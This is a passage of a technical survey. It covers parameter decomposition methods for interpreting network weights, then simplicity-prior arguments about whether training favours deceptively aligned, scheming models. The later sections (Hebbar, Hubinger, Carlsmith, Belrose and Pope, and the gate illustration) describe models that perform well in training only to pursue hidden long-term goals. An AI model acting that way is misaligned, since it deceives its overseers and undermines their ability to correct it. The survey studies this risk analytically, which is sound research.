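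Bushnaq and colleagues explain why this test is needed with a deliberately bad decomposition. It has one component for each training example, chosen to reproduce the network's output on that example, and a final component that makes the total match the weights. Each input needs only one component, but the result is a lookup table unrelated to how the network works. The test requires the output to stay the same under every combination of unneeded components. This decomposition fails because the components for other examples would interfere with the output.

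The language model had four layers and 67 million parameters. VPD found about 10,000 active pieces in its 24 weight matrices, with an average of 205 in use at each token. Many of the pieces in attention layers spanned several heads, and one query piece and one key piece captured a general behaviour of attending to the previous token, so attention heads were not the natural parts of this model.

The separation was only partial. Running the model with just the pieces rated as important raised its prediction loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. The output held up fairly well under 20 steps of adversarial search, but 320 steps destroyed it. Repeating the decomposition from another random start gave noticeably different pieces, with an average best-match similarity of 0.28, where 1 means identical. If a network can have many equally good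 decompositions, as Bushnaq and colleagues suggest may be the case, there may be no single correct list of modules.

In the online discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, one of the researchers expected the method to have trouble separating several circuits in one layer if the model used all of them at every token. A function used in almost every computation would present this difficulty.

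### Editing one behaviour at a time

Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, decompose only the parts that a model needs for chosen inputs and leave the rest in one large remainder. They applied this to two Python completions that the four-layer model gets right, "np" after "import numpy as" and "pd" after "import pandas as". Of the 77 pieces they found, 18 matched pieces from a separate decomposition for numpy, 19 matched pieces from one for pandas, and 32 seemed to serve both.

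In a larger, 12-layer model, the researchers exchanged the output patterns of two pairs of pieces. The model then completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", while its predictions on most other text hardly changed. Training the decomposition did not involve such exchanges, so the result is good evidence that the pieces correspond to separable parts of the model. However, the researchers acknowledge that memorised completions are an easy case.

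A whole skill was harder to separate. Vigouroux and Sharkey found 1,638 pieces that the four-layer model uses for CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages. A model made of only these pieces handled CSS fairly well and failed at other languages. But removing all 1,638 from the original model was not a good way to delete its knowledge of CSS, because the model also uses many of them for other text.

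Larger models are a further challenge. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) decomposed one matrix in each of three models and tested how interpretable the pieces were. The test gave a language model four texts that activated one piece and one text that activated another, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

| Model | VPD | Cao and colleagues' method |
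|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 37% | 68% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 20% | 62% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 22% | 57% |

The new method, ASPD, ties each piece to a pattern in the model's activations and trains it to reproduce the output of its own matrix. In Qwen, removing chosen ASPD pieces affected the intended features 6.7 times as selectively as removing random ones, while removing chosen VPD pieces was no more selective than removing random ones.

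Some of this clarity comes from the design, since each piece has to share its on-off switch with an activation feature. Cao and colleagues also leave out VPD's objective of keeping pieces separable when they are removed independently, because it had mixed or negative effects in their tests. Their pieces are easier to read and edit, but they have not passed VPD's stricter test of separability. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (September 2026), the scalability of parameter decomposition and the meaning of its components are both still under evaluation.

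### Functions spread over several layers

APD allows one component to include weights from every layer. Braun and colleagues tested this by splitting the 50 neurons of their toy network between two layers. The components again matched individual functions and included neurons from both layers, although more of them mixed two functions. The method is also biased against components that span layers, because it adds up the rank in each matrix, so a function spread over two layers can count as more complex than the same function in one.

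SPD and VPD have to reassemble these functions, because each of their pieces belongs to a single matrix. SPD succeeded in toy networks with two and three layers, where the researchers already knew which pieces belonged together. For language models, Bushnaq and colleagues group the pieces by minimising

cost = Σ s × (log2 k + α × r), summed over the groups

where k is the number of groups, s is how many tokens need the group, r is the number of pieces in it, and α sets the cost of including each piece. Larger groups save bits by reducing the number of names to list, but they also bring in pieces that a particular token does not need.

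Suppose there are 10,000 groups, so naming one takes 13.3 bits, and each piece in the named group adds α bits. Two pieces are each needed at 100 tokens, 90 of which are the same. Describing them as separate groups takes 200 × (13.3 + α) bits. Merging them into one group takes 110 × (13.3 + 2α) bits, which is fewer if α is below about 60. The number of modules in the shortest description therefore depends on α. Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune α carefully and mostly analysed individual pieces.

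This measure handles reused functions better than the graph score does, because it can keep a function separate when many different computations use it. Suppose a function is needed at 1,000 tokens and has ten callers, each needed at a different 100 of those tokens. Merging the function with one caller saves bits only if α is below about 1.5, so for larger values the function stays a separate component. If the function instead has a single caller that is needed at all 1,000 tokens, merging always saves bits.

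The method groups pieces by whether they are important at the same token, so it can miss an attention mechanism whose query and key pieces act at different tokens. It also can't identify two copies of a function. If a transformer stores the fact about Alice's boss in an early layer for some questions and in a late layer for others, the copies will rarely be important together, and the method will list them as unrelated components. Researchers would have to compare what the components do to their inputs to discover that they are copies, as Chen and colleagues did with the mechanisms in their small transformers.

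## Predicting learned algorithms from the length of internal calls

If a network stored each function once and called it by name, the lengths of the names could help predict what training produces. In *How complex are myopic imitators?*, Hebbar uses these lengths to compare a myopic imitator, which considers only its next output, with a deceptive one, which imitates people only because doing so serves its long-term aims.

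Either kind would be a short algorithm that calls functions from the model's library, or world model. A myopic imitator could consist of a single call:

humanResponse({context}, {humParams}, input)

A model that understands the world well must already have some function that predicts how people respond, so the new algorithm needs only that function's name and its arguments. The arguments specify the situation, the kind of person to imitate and the text to respond to.

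The method makes six assumptions:

- The trained model closely approximates a program that can reuse functions.
- It contains an interpreter that runs algorithms written as sequences of internal names.
- Training to zero error amounts to a random choice among the programs that fit the data, with more weight on shorter ones.
- Pretraining on general data builds the world model as reusable functions, which survive fine-tuning at no extra cost.
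- Fine-tuning adds a compressed algorithm made of internal names, whose length simply adds to that of the world model.
- The limits on running time are generous enough for every candidate algorithm, but too tight for a brute-force search through all programs.

Hebbar acknowledges that current networks don't fit these assumptions. Gradient descent may reach some programs much more easily than others, and standard transformers seem to need a second copy of a fact to use it in a later layer.

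The competing algorithms share one world model, so its length does not affect the comparison. An algorithm that gets some training examples wrong must also include a list of corrections. Identifying one example among a million takes about 20 bits, plus more bits to give the right answer, so a single mistake can outweigh the advantage of a much shorter name. Hebbar does not allow the algorithm to compress its corrections, because the compressor could be a new algorithm, possibly a deceptive one.

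### The cost of a name

A short program gives its shortest names to the functions it mentions most, much as Morse code gives the letter E a single dot. The number of bits needed to name x is about

−log2(references to x / all references)

In a program with 1,048,576 references, a function that accounts for 32 of them has a 15-bit name. If the program referred to it 16 times, the name would take 16 bits. Halving a function's share of the references adds one bit to its name. The shares must add up to 1, so shortening one name makes others longer.

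An efficient program would also use context, since some names tend to follow others. The cost then becomes

−log2 P(name | preceding names)

Suppose a function accounts for one in 32,768 references overall, but one in 32 after a particular name. Referring to it takes 15 bits on average, but only 5 bits after that name.

Hebbar gives the example of an algorithm x(y(z), w). If each of the four names takes 15 bits, the algorithm takes 60. But if the algorithm is well known as "xyz" and the model has learned about it from articles online, the model could use a pointer to that concept instead. Even if xyz is only one of the trillion most notable things, a pointer to it takes log2(10^12), or about 40 bits.

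Hebbar expects the probability of an algorithm to halve with each extra bit, just as the probability of finding a particular string somewhere in a long random string does. A 20-bit difference would therefore make one algorithm 2^20, or about a million, times as likely as the other.

The 40 bits cover only the pointer, and the model also needs an instruction to execute what it points to. If that instruction takes 15 bits, the pointer's advantage shrinks to 5 bits, or odds of 32 to 1. Context could even reverse the ranking. If the last three names in x(y(z), w) took 5 bits each because they often follow the first, the full algorithm would take 30 bits, fewer than the pointer.

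If pointers work this way, describing an algorithm online could make a model more likely to implement it. Hebbar therefore put the detailed comparisons in a document that simple web crawlers would not find. Hebbar reports that the comparisons usually favoured myopic imitators under the post's assumptions. However, one of the two leading candidates was a predictor of the training set that generalises terribly in some cases, so a short myopic algorithm isn't necessarily safe.

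### Can training data shorten a name?

Hebbar's weak salience hypothesis is that the relative lengths of two algorithms can depend on how often various tasks and concepts come up in the training data. The strong version adds that doubling the number of examples that require a concept shortens its name by one bit. The medium-strong version predicts this only if the new examples use the concept in novel ways.

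The strong hypothesis does not follow from the formula for name length, because the formula counts references inside the program, not examples in the data or calls at run time. For instance, a payroll program might call `leap` on one line and run that line once for each employee. Doubling the workforce would double the number of calls, but the code would still refer to `leap` once.

Hebbar suggests two indirect ways that data could lead to more internal references to a concept. A model that often needs the concept may develop a more detailed understanding of it, with more internal code that refers to it. More varied uses of the concept may also require more code. The strong hypothesis is true if the first effect is strong enough alone, but only the medium-strong version is true if both are needed. Hebbar is more doubtful about the strong hypothesis.

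Suppose the number of references to a concept grows as n^β, where n is the number of examples that need it, while the total number of references hardly changes. Each doubling of n then shortens the concept's name by β bits. Saving 20 bits would take about a million times as many examples under the strong hypothesis, where β = 1, and about a trillion times as many if β were 1/2. Repetition alone is therefore a slow way to shorten a name. Naming a combination that previously had no name, as with xyz, could save that many bits at once.

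### Experiments that bear on name length

No experiment seems to have measured the length of an internal name directly. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of Hebbar's concern about online descriptions, pretraining 6.9-billion-parameter language models on varying amounts of text about AI behaviour. Extra synthetic documents about misaligned AI made the models' behaviour more misaligned, while extra documents about aligned AI reduced the misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects without removing them.

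If we treat the scores as probabilities, the fall from 45% to 9% lowers the odds by a factor of about eight, or three bits. This supports the claim that descriptions of AI behaviour can influence a model, but shorter names are only one possible explanation. A model that learns to predict text might also imitate the AI characters it has read about, without any internal calls.

*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) studies how language models represent relations, such as that between a country and its capital. Models represent some relations linearly, so a simple formula maps the representation of France to that of Paris. The formation of these linear representations correlated strongly with how often the two terms appeared together in the pretraining data, at every stage of pretraining. Frequency may therefore affect how easily later layers can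 use a relation. However, this finding is a correlation, and a relation with a simple formula does not necessarily have a short internal call.

Other experiments measure how little information it takes to bring out an ability that a model already has. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) brought an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 to 91% accuracy on GSM8K, a benchmark of school math problems, by training only 13 parameters. These take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits, not counting the fixed method that turns them into changes to the model. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) found that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can achieve up to half of the performance gain from fine-tuning.

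The 13-number update required reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards for its own answers. Training on example answers needed updates 100 to 1,000 times as large to reach the same performance. A training method may therefore fail to find a short update even when one exists.

In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) propose a way to measure in bits what a model learns from fine-tuning. For each training example, they take the number of bits the model needs to encode the right answer just before it learns from that example. They subtract the average number of bits the final model needs on new examples, then add up the differences. If four training answers take 5, 1, 1 and 1 bits, and the final model needs an average of 1 bit per new answer, the total is 4 bits.

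The total can be small when training only has to select among abilities the model already has. For example, "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2" are all reasonable answers to "What is 2 + 2?", and one example can show which kind of answer the task requires. *Bits That Count* (2026) reports that a few bits in a single example can often bring a model to a large share of its best performance when the ability is already present.

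These results are consistent with a library of functions with short calls, and 208 bits is not far from Hebbar's 40 to 60. But a small update could also strengthen many separate rules at once, as a function vector might. The experiments put an upper bound on the number of bits needed to select an ability, but they don't show whether the model stores that ability as a single function.

### Pointing to a goal

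Arguments about deceptive alignment, or scheming, also use the idea of a short pointer. A deceptively aligned model behaves well during training only because this helps it pursue a different goal later. Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, argues that training would favour such models by default. Part of the argument assumes that training reliably finds the simplest solution, whatever path it takes through the possible weights. Hubinger calls an algorithm simple if it takes little code to write down.

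Hubinger divides a model into a world model, a procedure for achieving goals, and an objective. Any capable model needs the first two, so the comparison depends on the length of the objective. The table uses invented lengths to illustrate the argument.

| Type of model | What its objective has to specify | Length in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Internally aligned | The full training objective | 10,000 bits |
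| Corrigibly aligned | A pointer to the training objective in the world model | 40 bits |
| Deceptively aligned | Any simple long-term goal | 20 bits |

While running, the deceptive model infers that good performance will help it later and uses its world model to find out what counts as good performance, so it doesn't need to store the training objective as its own goal. This takes extra computation but, according to Hubinger, no extra code. As the training objective gets more complex, the deceptive model's goal stays the same length.

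Pointers greatly reduce the advantage of deception. In the example, the deceptive objective is 9,980 bits shorter than the full training objective but only 20 bits shorter than the pointer. The argument then depends on how long an accurate pointer has to be. Hubinger compares the pointer to the rule a duckling uses to find its mother. "Follow the first thing you see" is short, but it fails if the first thing is a human, and a rule that always picks out the real mother needs more detail. But if the world model makes it easy for a deceptive model to find out what training rewards, a pointer to the same information may be short too.

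Hubinger doesn't claim to know the size of the gap. Changing the training process might easily overcome a gap of 10 bits, but a gap of 10,000 bits might require a fundamentally different process. Hubinger accepts that the deceptive model's extra computation counts against it, but thinks this is a weak protection, because a strong preference for fast algorithms would make models generalise worse.

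### Fifty bits

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith doubts that the gap is large. Every capable model needs concepts such as honesty and reward, whatever its goals, so the relevant measure is how many extra parameters it needs to pursue a concept it already has. The Japanese aesthetic idea of wabi-sabi may take more parameters to represent than pleasure does, but once a model has both concepts, "go for that" could be equally short for either.

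A difference could remain if the model stored its concepts in a numbered list. Carlsmith imagines pleasure at position 15 and wabi-sabi at position 125,355. Writing these numbers in binary takes 4 and 17 bits, so pointing to pleasure would take 13 fewer bits. But this assumes that concepts that are simple to represent are also simple to point to, and Carlsmith sees no clear reason why they should be.

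Carlsmith also estimates how large the gap could be. If a model has 2^50 concepts that could become goals, each can have its own 50-bit label. At one parameter per bit, pointing to a typical goal takes at most 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model.

Whether 50 bits is a small difference depends on how training favours simplicity. Carlsmith prefers the explanation that a simpler algorithm leaves more parameters free for other work. In that case, 50 parameters out of a trillion would hardly matter. But if probability halves with each extra bit, as Hebbar assumes, a 50-bit advantage gives odds of about a quadrillion to one. Experiments with random weights showed steep penalties for complex functions on small tasks, but they don't show whether a similar penalty applies to goals inside a language model.

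Carlsmith points out that if simplicity alone determined a model's goal, a model trained only to collect gold coins might adopt "maximise hydrogen" if that were the simplest long-term goal. One way to avoid this strange conclusion is to assume that concepts that matter during training become easier to point to, much as in the salience hypotheses. But the intended goal and the reward matter a lot during training, so their names should get shorter too. Carlsmith concludes that schemers probably can have simpler goals than other models, but that the difference may be very small.

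### Is "simple" just another word for "likely"?

Belrose and Pope (2024) reject the whole argument from simplicity in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. Like Ebtekar and colleagues, they point out that if a language gives short descriptions to whatever is likely, calling a goal simple only restates that it is likely. The formula for name length has the same weakness, because it cannot predict an algorithm until someone finds out how often the network's internal program refers to each function.

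They also parody the argument for scheming. A network that overfits can do something very simple outside its training set, such as always giving the same answer, whereas a network that generalises has to behave in complex ways. By the argument's logic, training should favour overfitting, which is false.

The parody fails if "simple" means "short as a program", because the overfitting network also has to store the training answers. Belrose and Pope mention a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. Each sum has 19,999 possible values, so listing the answers takes about 14,000 bits, while the Python expression `a+b` takes 24. A preference for short programs would strongly favour generalisation here.

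One commenter on the essay applies the padding argument, which Bushnaq could prove only for programs. The commenter concludes that counting possible goals and comparing their lengths are two versions of the same argument, and that neither version predicts overfitting.

This is a better defense of simplicity priors in general than of the argument for scheming. A deceptive model and an aligned one can both fit the training data perfectly, so neither needs a list of exceptions. Which one is simpler then depends on how long their goals are in the network's own language, and nobody knows those lengths.

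Another commenter cites a video-game agent that learned to run to the right because the coin was always at the right edge. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of training episodes was enough to make the agent seek the coin, although many stranger rules would also have fitted the new data. The reply was that this agent was far too limited to scheme, so the experiment provides little evidence about models that could.

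Belrose and Pope also doubt that networks contain a function like `pursue(goal)`, with a separate place for the goal. A general procedure that accepts any goal has to keep information that is useless for its current one, so training may produce specialised behaviour instead. If a model consists mostly of narrow rules, as some models' arithmetic seems to, it may have no function that takes a short pointer to a goal as input.

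Their other evidence is that networks tend to learn smooth functions, whose outputs change little when the input changes slightly. A schemer must change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle signs that it can succeed, so it could have a short program and still be complex by this measure.

### An illustration with gates

The ranking can also change when we count gates. Suppose a planning function has a 15-bit name and takes 10,000 gates. An aligned model calls it once, with a 40-bit pointer to the training objective. A deceptive model has a 20-bit goal but calls the function twice, first to work out that it should perform well in training, then to work out how. The table leaves out the shared world model and the few gates that supply the goal.

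| Algorithm | Program length | Circuit size |
|---|---|---|
| Pointer to the training objective, one call | 55 bits | 10,000 gates |
| Simple long-term goal, two calls | 50 bits | 20,000 gates |

The deceptive algorithm's program is 5 bits shorter, so a prior based on program length favors it by 32 to 1. However, its circuit needs twice as many gates, because the second call requires another copy of the planner. Listing the extra gates would take about 320,000 bits, which is more than any plausible difference in length between the two goals' names.

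Hebbar's discount for well-known algorithms also disappears, because running xyz takes at least as many gates when the model accesses it through a pointer as when its parts are wired together directly.

The reversal depends on the second copy requiring extra weights. A network might already have planners at two depths, perhaps for predicting what people will do, and could use both for its own goal with a few extra connections. A looped network, or a model that writes out its reasoning, could run a single planner twice. The second call would then take more time but few extra weights, and the deceptive algorithm could again be the simpler of the two.
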